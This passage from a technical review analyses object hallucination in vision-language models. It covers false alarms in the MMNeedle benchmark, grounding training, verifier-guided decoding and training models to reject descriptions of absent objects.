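Psychologists apply the same reasoning to people searching a display. *Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions and saccadic targeting* describes a version in which the observer compares each object with the target separately and answers "present" if the highest similarity passes a criterion.

A p of 0.026 makes the formula fit GPT-4o with 40 photos. The predictions for the other haystacks follow from that one value:

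| Photos | Layout | Predicted false-alarm rate (calculated) | Observed for GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | one 2 × 2 grid | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | ten single photos | 23.2% | 10.6% |
| 16 | one 4 × 4 grid | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| 40 | ten 2 × 2 grids | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| 64 | one 8 × 8 grid | 81.5% | 96.9% |
| 160 | ten 4 × 4 grids | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| 640 | ten 8 × 8 grids | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The formula fits fairly well for one with a single adjustable number. The match for 40 photos is not evidence for the formula, because p was chosen to fit that result, and almost any plausible p would predict a rate close to 100% for the two largest haystacks. Only the other four results are useful tests. The prediction is within 4 points of the observed rate for 4 and 16 photos, but it is more than twice the observed rate for 10 photos and 15 points too low for 64.

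The layout could explain both misfits. The ten photos were separate images, which may make each one easier to judge. The 64 were packed into one grid whose 2,048-pixel width exceeded the 2,000-pixel limit for OpenAI's models. To match the observed rates, p would have to be 0.011 for the separate photos and 0.053 for the 8 × 8 grid. The number of photos, the size of the joined image and the number of grids all change between settings, so the table isn't enough to attribute the rise to the number of photos alone.

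A cleaner test keeps the layout fixed and compares one grid with ten grids of the same kind. If F₁ is the false-alarm rate for one grid, the formula predicts 1 − (1 − F₁)¹⁰ for ten, with no p to choose:

| Model | Ten 2 × 2 grids: predicted (calculated) | observed | Ten 4 × 4 grids: predicted (calculated) | observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.8% | 45.9% | 98.2% | 61.6% |
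| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 66.4% | 32.9% | 98.7% | 44.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 73.1% | 45.4% | 98.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4V | 51.7% | 64.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 65.2% | 99.2% | 98.7% |

OpenAI's two models roughly follow the formula, though they made somewhat more false claims than it predicts for the 2 × 2 grids. The other three models made far fewer than predicted. Under the formula, adding photos can only raise the false-alarm rate, but Claude's rate fell from 61.6% with 160 photos to 46.6% with 640, and Gemini Pro 1.0's fell from 44.0% to 12.9%.

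These models may have required a closer match when there were more photos, or stopped comparing each photo with the caption. Their hit rates also fell, which fits either explanation. Claude's fell from 83.8% with ten photos to 54.1% with 640.

### What a good searcher does in a bigger haystack

Experiments on people show that extra objects can produce false signals without necessarily producing false alarms. Baldassi, Megna and Burr (2006), in *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors*, briefly showed observers a striped patch, either alone or among up to 15 upright ones, and asked which way it was tilted and by how much. When the patch was alone, observers made small errors and had little confidence in them. When it was among 15 others, observers who got the direction wrong saw a strong tilt and were confident about it. In the paper's model, each patch gives a noisy signal and the observer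 goes by the strongest, which is more likely to be a large error when there are more patches. MMNeedle recorded no confidence ratings, so it can't show whether false claims in large haystacks are also confident.

*Confidence in incomplete visual search* reports a different result for the presence question. As the search area grew, participants' hit rate fell, but their rate of false alarms (reporting a target that was absent) did not change significantly.

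Decision theory predicts something close to this. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, studied a task with the same structure as MMNeedle: observers saw 19 possible places for a quarter of a second, then either reported that the target was absent or clicked on its location. The rule that gives the most correct answers is to choose the option k with the highest value of

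$$\ln p_k + d'_k R_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d'_k)^2$$

Here p_k is the probability, before looking, that the target is at place k. R_k is the evidence found at that place, and d′_k is how detectable the target is there when the observer knows where to look. The answer "absent" is k = 0, for which only the first term remains.

Suppose, as in MMNeedle, that the target is absent half the time and otherwise equally likely to be at any of n places, with the same d′ at each. A little algebra shows that a place beats "absent" only if its evidence exceeds

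$$\frac{\ln n}{d'} + \frac{d'}{2}$$

The bar rises with the number of photos. For a searcher with a d′ of 3 for each photo, the bar is 2.27 with 10 photos and 3.19 with 160. The false-alarm rate is about 11% in both cases, but the target passes 77% of the time with 10 photos and only 42% of the time with 160.

This ideal searcher's hit rate falls as the number of photos grows. GPT-4o's hit rate instead stayed at 99% or more between 10 and 160 photos, while its false-alarm rate rose from 10.6% to 98.7%. One would expect this if the model applied the same threshold to each photo however many photos there were. To keep its false-alarm rate at 10.6% with 160 photos, its chance of a false match would have to drop from about 2.7% per photo to about 0.07%.

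GPT-4o's criterion, c, falls from −0.54 with 10 photos to −1.52 with 40 and about −2.75 with 160. This doesn't necessarily mean the model became more biased towards yes on each photo, because c describes its answer for the whole haystack. Even if the model applied the same standard to every photo, c would fall as the number of photos grew.

### Yes/no measures and many locations

The same objection applies to d′, because a d′ for a whole haystack depends on both how well the observer or model judges each photo and how many photos there are. Zhang and Geisler's observers had an average d′ of 2.17 when a cue told them which place to judge and 1.22 when they had to search all 19, though their eyesight was the same in both tasks. GPT-4o's d′ fell from 3.57 with 10 photos to 2.26 with 40, but this does not necessarily mean that it judged each photo less well.

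The d′ values also depend on what counts as a hit. When the target is present, MMNeedle's existence score accepts any location the model gives, even a wrong one. Zhang and Geisler count only a click in the right place as a hit and call the others "false hits". By that convention, GPT-4o's d′ with 40 photos falls from 2.26 to 0.52, and Claude's falls from 0.53 to −1.58. The value can be negative because a false alarm counts at any location, while a hit must be in the right place. GPT-4o still scores higher than the other four models, including Claude, but neither number means much on its own.

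Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, explain why treating each location as a separate yes/no test doesn't solve this. Separate tests can't represent a response that reports the target at the wrong location. They give each location its own correct-rejection rate, although an observer who answers "absent" rejects all locations at once. They also don't specify the response when the evidence passes the threshold at two locations.

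Their alternative gives each location its own sensitivity and threshold, and the observer chooses the location whose evidence exceeds its threshold by the most. Fitting that model requires knowing which locations were chosen in wrong answers. MMNeedle's score tables give only totals, which leaves at least one of its findings ambiguous. The models were more accurate when the photo was in a corner of a grid than when it was near the center, especially Gemini Pro 1.5 and LLaVA-Llama-3. They may recognize photos in corners better, or they may name corners more often. Knowing which positions the models named when the photo was absent would help distinguish these explanations.

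### How many of the absent photos were really absent

All of these calculations take the test's labels as correct, although some of the absent captions may fit another photo in the haystack.

*ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how often MSCOCO captions fit photos other than their own. "A herd of zebras standing together in the field", for example, fits several photos of zebras. The researchers took 1,332 captions from a 5,000-photo part of the collection and had five image-search programs each propose the five best photos for every caption. Paid workers then judged the proposals. Once matches from an earlier study were added, the average caption fitted 8.47 photos, where MSCOCO lists one. *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning* (2025) cites these results to argue that benchmarks that allow one right answer per item can become unreliable.

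If a caption matches an average of 8.47 photos, including its original, then it has 7.47 unlisted matches among the other 4,999 photos, or about 0.15% of them. If MMNeedle's haystacks are random samples of similar photos, and every caption has the same number of matches, the formula for false matches also gives the chance that a haystack contains a real unlisted match. About half of the workers' positive judgments were only "Partially YES", so a stricter estimate is half of 8.47, minus the original photo, or about 3.2 unlisted matches per caption.

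| Photos | Absent trials that contain a match (calculated) | Counting full matches only (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6% | 3% |
| 160 | 21% | 10% |
| 640 | 62% | 34% |

The more appropriate estimate depends on the instruction. One partial match in the workers' guidelines pairs a caption describing a gray horse in a field with a photo of two horses, one gray and one white. A model asked for the photo that "best matches" the caption could reasonably choose that photo.

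Both columns could be too high or too low. Workers saw at most 25 photos per caption, and even each program's fifth choice was a full or partial match 61 to 69% of the time, so there are probably many more matches that nobody judged. But matches are unevenly spread, since a caption about a man playing tennis fits far more photos than one about an unusual scene. If half of the captions had no other match and the rest had twice the average, the 62% would fall to 43%, though the figures for the smaller haystacks would hardly change.

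On the broader estimate, up to 9% of GPT-4o's "false" claims with 40 photos, 22% with 160 and 62% with 640 may have been true, meaning that some photo in the haystack did fit. But few of the claims with 640 photos can have pointed to the right photo, since GPT-4o found only 1% of the listed targets there.

Removing the mislabelled trials would barely improve GPT-4o's score. Even if it answered "present" in all of them, its false-alarm rate in the remaining trials would be 63% with 40 photos, 98% with 160 and 99% with 640. In the candidate formula, real matches account for about 0.15 of the 2.6 percentage points in p.

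Missing labels also affect the retrieval scores, because a model gets no credit for picking another photo that also fits. In Chun and colleagues' study, workers accepted more than 80% of each model's first choices, although the models' official accuracy was below 60%. Some of the exact accuracies in MMNeedle are probably too low for the same reason.

Researchers can correct for this, as *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) did when it re-scored a retrieval method on MSCOCO with the additional matches from *ECCV Caption* and from another set of corrections. Correcting MMNeedle's absent trials the same way would require new judgments, because the existing ones cover only a small part of the 40,000 photos MMNeedle draws on.

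The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates because all the models received the same trials. With 40 photos, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was 19 points higher than Claude's. On the broader estimate, only about 6% of those trials contained a real but unlisted match, so even if GPT-4o recognized these matches better than Claude did, that could explain at most about a third of the gap.

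## Whether training on object locations reduces invented objects

MMNeedle compared finished models from different companies, so it can't show whether better retrieval causes false claims. Researchers can test this more directly by training several copies of one model, teaching only some of them to locate objects, and comparing how often each copy mentions objects that aren't in the image.

Intuitively, training on object locations should reduce invented objects. A model trained only on captions can often predict objects from the type of scene, such as towels and umbrellas on a beach, but to draw a box around "the dog beside the boat", it has to find that dog.

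### The claims of 2023

Two models from 2023, Shikra and Ferret, are often associated with this idea. Shikra reads and writes coordinates as ordinary text, without extra vocabulary or a separate detection program. Ferret, from Columbia University and Apple, also accepts points and free-form shapes. In slides about Ferret, You, Zhang and colleagues list "Less Hallucination" and "More Trustworthy" among the benefits of spatial understanding. The paper's abstract reports "a remarkable alleviation in object hallucination".

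Geigle and colleagues think there was only weak evidence that training on object locations reduces invented objects. The evidence came mainly from yes/no questions about MSCOCO photos, which most multimodal models are also trained on, and it didn't cover free-form descriptions.

Ferret's training data include 130,000 "hard negatives", examples in which a tempting answer is wrong, in addition to 1.1 million examples of referring and grounding. Practice at rejecting tempting answers could reduce false claims even without training on boxes.

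Later figures for Shikra don't support the idea either. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Shikra with LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model from the same year, on AMBER's free descriptions. Both models mentioned about 51% of the objects in the images, but 11.4% of the objects Shikra mentioned were absent, compared with 7.8% for LLaVA-1.5. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on object locations, because the models differ in many other ways and LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on some grounding tasks.

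### The same models with and without location training

Geigle and colleagues trained 16 small models for a cleaner test. Each combines an image encoder, a language model and a connector that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. The language models were Vicuna 1.5 (7 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 billion) and the smaller Phi-3-mini. They paired Vicuna with two kinds of connector and the other two models with one each, for a total of four set-ups.

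Each set-up has four versions. The base version learned from 400,000 short captions, 23,000 long captions and 170,000 yes/no questions. The other three added 640,000 referring expressions, 150,000 captions with boxes, or both. The procedure was otherwise the same, so differences between versions should come from the added data. (The version with both additions had more than twice as many training examples as the base version, so it also had more practice overall.)

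Besides MSCOCO, the researchers tested the 16 models on Objects365, a photo collection that none of them had trained on. It has labels for 365 kinds of object, including MSCOCO's 80. CHAIR's synonym list covers only those 80, so the researchers wrote a new version of CHAIR that matches phrases to objects by similarity of meaning. They tuned it to give roughly the same scores as the original on MSCOCO.

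The table shows, in percent, the share of correct boxes on RefCOCO, POPE accuracy with adversarial objects, and CHAIR per object in short captions. RefCOCO is a standard collection of referring expressions, and a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Arrows lead from the base version to the one trained on referring expressions, then to the one with both kinds of location training. The base versions have no RefCOCO score because they never learned to write boxes.

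| Set-up | RefCOCO, correct boxes | POPE accuracy, MSCOCO | CHAIR, Objects365 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 | 65.4 → 71.5 | 75.8 → 79.9 → 79.9 | 14.51 → 12.74 → 12.48 |
| Phi-3 | 67.1 → 73.3 | 81.9 → 83.5 → 81.8 | 12.99 → 13.30 → 12.27 |
| Vicuna | 61.9 → 73.7 | 81.4 → 81.9 → 82.4 | 12.44 → 12.85 → 12.60 |
| Vicuna, second connector | 30.6 → 42.2 | 78.0 → 78.4 → 76.0 | 15.82 → 15.81 → 16.68 |

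Training on captions with boxes as well as referring expressions improved the location score in every set-up, by 6 to 12 points, but had little effect on false claims. Vicuna's location score rose by almost 12 points, while its POPE accuracy rose by half a point, less than the standard error of about 0.7 points. Its CHAIR score fell from 12.85% to 12.60%, but it had been 12.44% with no location training.

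The Llama-3 results support the 2023 claims most strongly. With both kinds of location training, the model's CHAIR score fell by two points while its coverage rose slightly. For detailed descriptions, its CHAIR score fell from 30.8% to 26.4%. But for Vicuna with the second connector, the same training raised the score for detailed descriptions from 31.5% to 35.1%. Geigle and colleagues call the differences negligible. Some aren't small, but they go in both directions, and the paper gives one result per version, so readers can't tell how much of the variation is due to chance in training.

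A second measure, FaithScore, gave similar results. It uses a language model to split each caption into individual claims, including colors, counts and relations, and another model to check each claim against the image. In short captions, training on object locations never changed the share of confirmed claims by 1.5 points or more.

### Why a fall in POPE accuracy is ambiguous

Location training sometimes made POPE accuracy much worse. The clearest case is Llama-3 on the 285 Objects365 categories that MSCOCO doesn't label. With both kinds of location training, its accuracy on randomly chosen absent objects fell from 78.5% to 67.6%, but its accuracy on adversarial ones rose from 58.2% to 61.3%.

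These figures don't show whether the model made more false claims. Half of POPE's questions concern present objects, so accuracy depends on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F together:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(H + 1 - F)$$

Accuracy fell by 10.9 points, so the gap between H and F shrank by 21.8 points. The model may have missed more present objects, reported more absent ones, or both. The table below gives two hypothetical explanations that both reproduce the published accuracies for Llama-3. They assume a hit rate of 90% before location training and the same questions about present objects in both versions of the test.

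| | Hit rate | False alarms, random | False alarms, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before location training | 90% | 33% | 74% |
| After, if the model says yes less often | 60% | 25% | 37% |
| After, if the model says yes more often | 95% | 60% | 72% |

In one explanation, location training halves the false claims about adversarial objects. In the other, it nearly doubles those about random objects.

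The rest of the POPE results favor the explanation that the model says yes less often. Geigle and colleagues tested all four set-ups on three sets of questions: MSCOCO, Objects365 with MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object, and Objects365 with the other 285. In all 12 combinations, training on referring expressions alone lowered accuracy for random objects and raised it for adversarial ones. A model that says yes less often would produce this pattern, because it would lose the same number of hits in both versions but avoid more false alarms in the adversarial one, where it made more to begin with. Confirming this would require the hit and false-alarm rates, or the share of yes answers.

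### Captions that must include boxes

Location training might fail to help because the model doesn't use its ability to locate objects when it writes an ordinary caption. Geigle and colleagues therefore also asked the trained models to write captions that include a bounding box for every object mentioned.

On Objects365, this lowered the CHAIR score of all eight models that had learned to write such captions, by between 0.01 and 2.4 points. Coverage also fell for all eight, by 2 to 4 points. On MSCOCO, coverage fell by 5 to 8 points, while CHAIR rose for five models and fell for three.

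For Vicuna with both kinds of location training, the published averages imply that 100 ordinary captions of Objects365 photos mention about 156 real objects and 23 invented ones. When boxes are required, 100 captions mention about 134 real objects and 18 invented ones. Requiring boxes thus removed about 22 correct mentions (14%) and five invented ones (22%), so the drop in invented objects is not fully explained by the captions mentioning fewer objects overall.

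The researchers' examples show that a model can still invent objects under this requirement. For a painting of a vase and oranges, Vicuna described a woman who wasn't there and gave her a box. In another picture, it described two elephants, but the second elephant's box contained a rhinoceros. In a third, the box surrounded an apple, but the caption wrongly called it peeled. The woman is the only one of these objects that the model couldn't have located. In the other two pictures, the model found the right place but misdescribed what was there, which better localization wouldn't prevent.

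The model's training helps explain why it produced a box for the woman. It writes boxes the same way it writes words, by choosing a likely continuation, and in its training captions a mention of a person often came with four box coordinates. The referring expressions also came with matching regions. Neither task taught the model to leave out an object it couldn't locate.

Geigle and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. They trained each model for two to four days on one consumer graphics card, with less data than many others use, so more location training might still help. They also relied on automatic measures and inspected only a few examples by hand.

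### A partly conflicting result from 2025

In *PostAlign*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more benefit from grounding. They started from two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, tried several kinds of training, and used POPE on MSCOCO photos as one of their tests. The table gives the range of accuracy changes across the three versions of POPE and both model sizes.

| Added to the model | Change in POPE accuracy, in points |
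| --- | --- |
| Writing a box for a description | −1.3 to +1.0 |
| Writing captions with boxes | −0.5 to +1.7 |
| Both | +1.2 to +2.5 |
| A separate grounding module with rejection | +3.3 to +6.4 |

The result for both text-based tasks together nearly matches one of Geigle and colleagues' results, although it seems to contradict their overall findings. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna as its language model, and Vicuna also gained 1.0 to 2.1 points on MSCOCO photos when Geigle and colleagues trained it on both tasks. Their other set-ups as a group didn't show that gain, and neither did Vicuna on the 285 other kinds of object, where accuracy fell in two of the three versions of the test. *PostAlign* has no comparable test with less familiar objects and doesn't report CHAIR or coverage, so it doesn't overturn the result for captions.

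With the separate module, the model outputs a location marker when it processes a question about an object, and a decoder turns that marker into a mask and a box. If the object is absent, the model learns to output a rejection marker instead, which gives an empty mask and box. An extra term in the training objective penalizes the model for choosing the wrong marker.

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of this module on HaloQuest, a benchmark that includes questions with a false premise, such as asking for the breed of a dog when there is no dog. Without the module, the smaller model scored 2.0% on these questions in human evaluation. Learning to produce masks and boxes raised the score to 9.9%. Adding rejection, which teaches the model that a location may not exist, raised it to 33.2%, so the full system still failed on about two thirds of the questions. Location training helped, but about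 three quarters of the improvement came from rejection.

Another of their experiments suggests why learning to locate objects might do so little by itself. They asked for descriptions of 500 MSCOCO photos, then removed the photos and compared the outputs. Of the samples with an invented object, 89.2% still had a hallucination without the image. If most invented objects come from the language model's expectations about text, linking words more closely to visible objects doesn't remove the source of the error.

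### Coverage against invention

The length of a description affects how often models invent objects more than any location training Geigle and colleagues tried. When they asked the base version of Vicuna to describe Objects365 photos in detail, its captions grew from about 10 words to 94. Coverage rose from 27% to 45%, and CHAIR rose from 12% to 26%. The averages imply that the longer captions mentioned real objects about three times as often and invented ones about eight times as often.

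Other models behave similarly. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that hallucination in InstructBLIP's captions was about ten times higher when the prompt requested long captions instead of short ones. A likely reason is that a model names the most obvious objects first and must then add smaller or less certain ones to make the caption longer, which raises the proportion of guesses.

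A training method can therefore lower CHAIR by making a model mention less. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less*, measured this effect in preference optimization, a popular remedy for false object claims. It trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Lee tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 MSCOCO photos. Other groups had trained all four this way. All four had lower CHAIR scores and lower coverage than the original model.

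RLAIF-V had the lowest CHAIR score of the versions, 3.4% compared with 14.4% for the original model, but coverage fell from 80.5% to 68.4%. Its captions were 93 words long, compared with 90 for the original model, so the drop in coverage was not apparent from caption length.

Lee made the original model stop earlier to find out how much of the improvement came from naming fewer objects. At each step, a language model assigns a score to every possible next piece of text, including a marker that ends the answer. Adding a constant to the end marker's score shortens the captions without retraining. Lee chose the constant so that the original model's coverage matched the trained version's, then compared their CHAIR scores.

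At RLAIF-V's coverage, the shortened captions had a CHAIR score of about 7.7%. Stopping early thus achieved 61% of the improvement, and lower coverage can't explain the remaining 4.3 points. For three of the four versions, early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement across two sets of photos. The fourth, HA-DPO, improved so little that its share is too uncertain to interpret.

Lee also made the trained versions write more. This recovered only 2 to 9% of the coverage that the three versions had lost, because at least 94% of the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption. The original model's caption of the same photo named about half of the missing objects. The training seems to have made these versions less likely to name certain objects at all, even in longer captions.

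Reducing false mentions can still be worth losing some correct ones. Lee's averages imply that 100 captions from the original model name about 236 real objects and 85 invented ones, counting each object once per caption. The figures for RLAIF-V are about 200 and 16, so the training removed about 69 false mentions and 36 correct ones.

The trade-off between coverage and invented objects is not fixed either. Lee took the objects that only the original model had named and added those it was most confident about to RLAIF-V's captions. On 500 new photos, the combined captions' coverage was within a point of the original model's, and 21.6% of the objects they named were absent, compared with 26.9% for the original model. More than half of the added objects were wrong, but RLAIF-V's own captions were accurate enough to keep the combined error rate below the original model's.

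Lee's POPE results show how much of a change in accuracy can come from the threshold alone. RLAIF-V scored 3.4 to 5.6 points below the original model. When Lee shifted the original model's threshold so that it answered yes as often as each trained version, the original's accuracy was always within 0.8 points of that version's. The training differs from Geigle's, but a shift of this kind would explain the regular pattern in Geigle's POPE scores.

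All of this concerns one model from 2023 and one request for a detailed description, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

### Checking each object while the caption is being written

Training on object locations gives a model practice at finding objects but does not ensure that it uses that practice when it writes. Several methods from 2026 take a more direct approach, checking each object as the model writes and intervening only where the check fails. They do not require retraining the model.

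*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) describes a method that suppresses conflicting signals inside the model. It lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score on MSCOCO from 15.9% to 11.2% while keeping coverage close to the original level.

Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, aim to limit the expected share of invented objects in each image. They add random noise to the image's features, then subtract the same noise, and measure how much each change reduces the score of a word. Calling these reductions r₊ and r₋, they compute

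$$M = |r_+ + r_-| - |r_+ - r_-|$$

If the word depends on something visible, both changes should weaken it. For example, reductions of 3 and 2 give M = 5 − 1 = 4. If the word has no visual support, the effects should be random, so M should be negative as often as positive. Reductions of 3 and −2 give M = 1 − 5 = −4.

The number of negative values then estimates how many positive ones are due to chance. If 40 words have an M of at least 2 and four have an M of −2 or less, an estimated four of the 40, or 10%, are unsupported. The method uses the lowest cutoff that keeps this estimated share under the desired limit and suppresses the words below it. The limit holds only if unsupported words give symmetric values of M, an assumption that Liu and colleagues describe as approximate.

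Yang and colleagues published the most detailed test of such a check, which they call verifier-guided decoding. Whenever the model names an object, a small program called a verifier estimates the risk that the object is absent from the image. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system goes back to just before the name, blocks that name and its synonyms, and lets the model continue from there.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention mechanism. For each object name, the verifier receives the share of attention that each head gives to the image and the share it gives to a fixed marker at the start of the input, plus three measures of the model's confidence. It combines these 2,051 numbers in a weighted sum. Yang and colleagues set the weights using more than 4,000 object mentions that CHAIR had labelled as real or invented.

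Confidence alone did not reliably identify invented objects. Yang and colleagues scored each verifier by how often it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen invented mention than to a randomly chosen real one, where 50% is chance. The verifier that used only the confidence measures scored about 70%, and using it slightly raised the CHAIR score. The verifier that used all the measures scored 93.5%. The weights matter because attention to the start marker rises in some heads and falls in others when the model invents an object. A plain average over the heads was no better than chance.

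With the threshold set to accept 90% of real mentions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 7.8% to 4.4%, while coverage barely changed, from 51.0% to 50.8%. The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 36.4% to 19.1%. OWL, a competing method, reached the same CHAIR score, but its coverage was only 34.9%.

The check removes fewer invented objects than its accuracy might suggest. Under the bell-curve model, 93.5% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1, and a verifier with that sensitivity would catch about 80% of invented objects while accepting 90% of mentions of real ones. One reason the check removes fewer is that the model may replace one absent object with another when it rewrites the text.

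A stricter threshold brought back the usual trade-off between avoiding invented objects and coverage. When the verifier accepted only 70% of real mentions, the CHAIR score fell to 2.8% and coverage to 38.2%. The benefit was much smaller on 4,500 photos from NoCaps, which includes many kinds of object that MSCOCO lacks. With the verifier from MSCOCO, the share of captions that mentioned an object known to be absent fell only from 8.9% to 7.9%. The method took about 1.6 times as long as ordinary captioning.

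The near-perfect coverage applies only to LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, the 90% setting lowered the CHAIR score on AMBER from 7.4% to 1.9%, but coverage fell from 68.4% to 55.6%. For Shikra, CHAIR fell from 11.4% to 4.3% and coverage from 51.1% to 47.4%. Shikra's training focused on linking words to locations in the image, yet checking each object still cut the share of its mentioned objects that were invented by more than half.

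## Asking a model to locate a person, object or button that is absent

In referring expression comprehension, the user chooses which object the model should locate, whereas in captioning the model chooses which objects to mention. If the user asks for "the man with the red umbrella" and nobody in the picture fits, the model's usual error is to draw a box around somebody else.

The standard tests leave out absent targets, largely because of how researchers collected the descriptions. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Referring to Any Person*, trace the first large collection to a two-player game. One player described an object in a picture and the other had to find it, so every description referred to an object that was there. The later RefCOCO collections also pair each description with one matching object. Training on such data gives a model no examples of requests it should turn down.

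### HumanRef: descriptions of people who are not there

In March 2025, Jiang and colleagues published HumanRef, a test that includes requests to find people who are not in the picture. It has 6,000 descriptions of people, in six groups of 1,000. In five groups, at least one person in the picture fits the description, which may concern clothing, position, an interaction, a chain of reasoning or a celebrity's name. Nobody in the picture fits the descriptions in the sixth group.

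The descriptions of absent people are hard to reject. For the training data, the researchers had a language model alter real descriptions slightly, such as by changing "the person wearing a blue hat" to "the person wearing a red hat". They kept an altered description only if Molmo, a multimodal model, found nobody who matched it. For the test, they created 1,000 new descriptions with manual annotation. The test pictures contain 8.6 people on average, so someone usually nearly fits the description, much as in POPE's adversarial questions.

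The rejection score is the share of these 1,000 descriptions for which the model draws no box. For the other 5,000, the main score is DensityF1. It combines precision (the share of the model's boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of the people described who get a box), and it penalizes models that draw too many boxes. A program that boxes everyone in the picture has a recall of 100% but a DensityF1 of 18.9.

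| Model | Location (DensityF1) | Absent people rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RexSeek-7B | 82.3 | 54.1% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 72.6 | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 59.5 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.2 | 7.1% |
| ChatRex-7B | 55.6 | 0.0% |
| Groma-7B | 42.1 | 0.0% |
| Ferret-7B | 34.3 | 2.0% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 31.9 | 54.9% |
| DINO-X | 23.3 | 36.0% |

Five of the nine models rejected less than 10% of the absent people. Scores for locating people and for rejecting absent ones are nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.2, so these results provide no evidence that models that locate people better are worse at rejecting absent ones. Molmo gives points instead of boxes, and a point anywhere on the right person counts, which is easier than matching a box. InternVL-2.5 found only 29.8% of the people it should have found, so its high rejection score may partly reflect a tendency to give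 few boxes.

High scores on the familiar location tests did not reliably indicate that a model would reject descriptions of absent people. On RefCOCOg, a version of RefCOCO with longer descriptions, ChatRex gave a correct box for 88.6% of the test descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL for 87.2% and RexSeek for 84.4%. When HumanRef described people who were absent from the image, ChatRex rejected 0% of the descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL 7.1% and RexSeek 54.1%.

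ChatRex, Groma and RexSeek choose from a list of boxes that a separate component has already drawn. This stops a model from boxing an empty patch of wall, but it can still choose a real person who doesn't fit the description. ChatRex and Groma did this every time the person described was absent.

### Training the same model with and without absent people

Jiang and colleagues used their own model, RexSeek, to test the effect of the training data. The HumanRef training set has 103,028 descriptions, of which 13,310 (13%) describe someone who is not in the image. When trained without those 13,310, RexSeek rejected none of the test's 1,000 descriptions of absent people, compared with 541 when trained with them.

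Chance can't explain a difference of that size. The experiment doesn't show what rejection training costs, though, because Jiang and colleagues give no location score for the version without it. The full RexSeek has the best location score in the table, so the two abilities can at least coexist in one model. (It had the advantage of training on descriptions in HumanRef's style, which the others did not.)

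RexSeek still boxed somebody in 459 of the 1,000 cases. One reason may be that the researchers filtered the training data by discarding every altered description for which Molmo found a match. This removed descriptions that still fit someone in the image, but probably also the most misleading ones, where someone looked similar enough for Molmo to match them by mistake.

### Why training only on present targets removes the answer "none"

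*Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that built the caption verifier) attributes the problem to the training loss. Training a model only on targets that are present encourages it to guess, just as testing only on them does, because a random box is occasionally right and "none" never is.

The effect is easy to derive for ordinary training, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. At each step, the model gives a score z to every possible next piece of text and converts the scores into probabilities p. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct piece. When the correct answer is a box, the loss depends on the score for "none" as follows:

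$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{none}}} = p_{\text{none}}$$

This is always positive, so reducing the loss means lowering the score for "none". Every example with a box lowers that score, whatever the picture shows, and without examples of absent targets, no example raises it. The model may still be able to detect that the target is missing, but training does not connect that information to its answer.

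Reinforcement learning might seem to avoid this, since the model tries out answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. Yang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to the same request, eight in their case, and compares them. In the usual version, an answer with reward r gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

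Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the target is absent, and "none" scores 1 while a box scores 0. If all eight answers in a group are boxes, they all score 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a model outputs "none" 1% of the time, 92% of its groups will contain only boxes.

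### The remedy: RC-GRPO

Yang and colleagues published a method called refusal-calibrated GRPO (RC-GRPO) in August 2026. They trained on 2,000 examples from FineCops-Ref, a collection whose creators made absent targets by altering descriptions or editing pictures. The target was present in half of the examples and absent in the rest. Yang's team instructed the model to output "There are none" if the object didn't exist.

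If none of the sampled answers is a refusal, the method forces the model to produce one. It then computes a reward, an advantage and a probability under the current model for this answer, as it does for the others. When the target is absent and the answers are seven boxes and one forced "none", each box gets an advantage of −0.38 and "none" gets +2.65, which gives the model a training signal.

The forced answer could teach a model to refuse too often, which the rewards try to prevent:

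| Answer | Target present | Target absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box with an IoU of at least 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Poorer box | 0 | 0 |
| "None" | −1 | 1 |

When the target is present, a poor box therefore scores higher than "none". In a group with four good boxes, three poor ones and one "none", the advantages are +0.90 for each good box, −0.54 for each poor box and −1.98 for "none". If "none" had a reward of 0 instead of −1, it would have the same advantage as a poor box.

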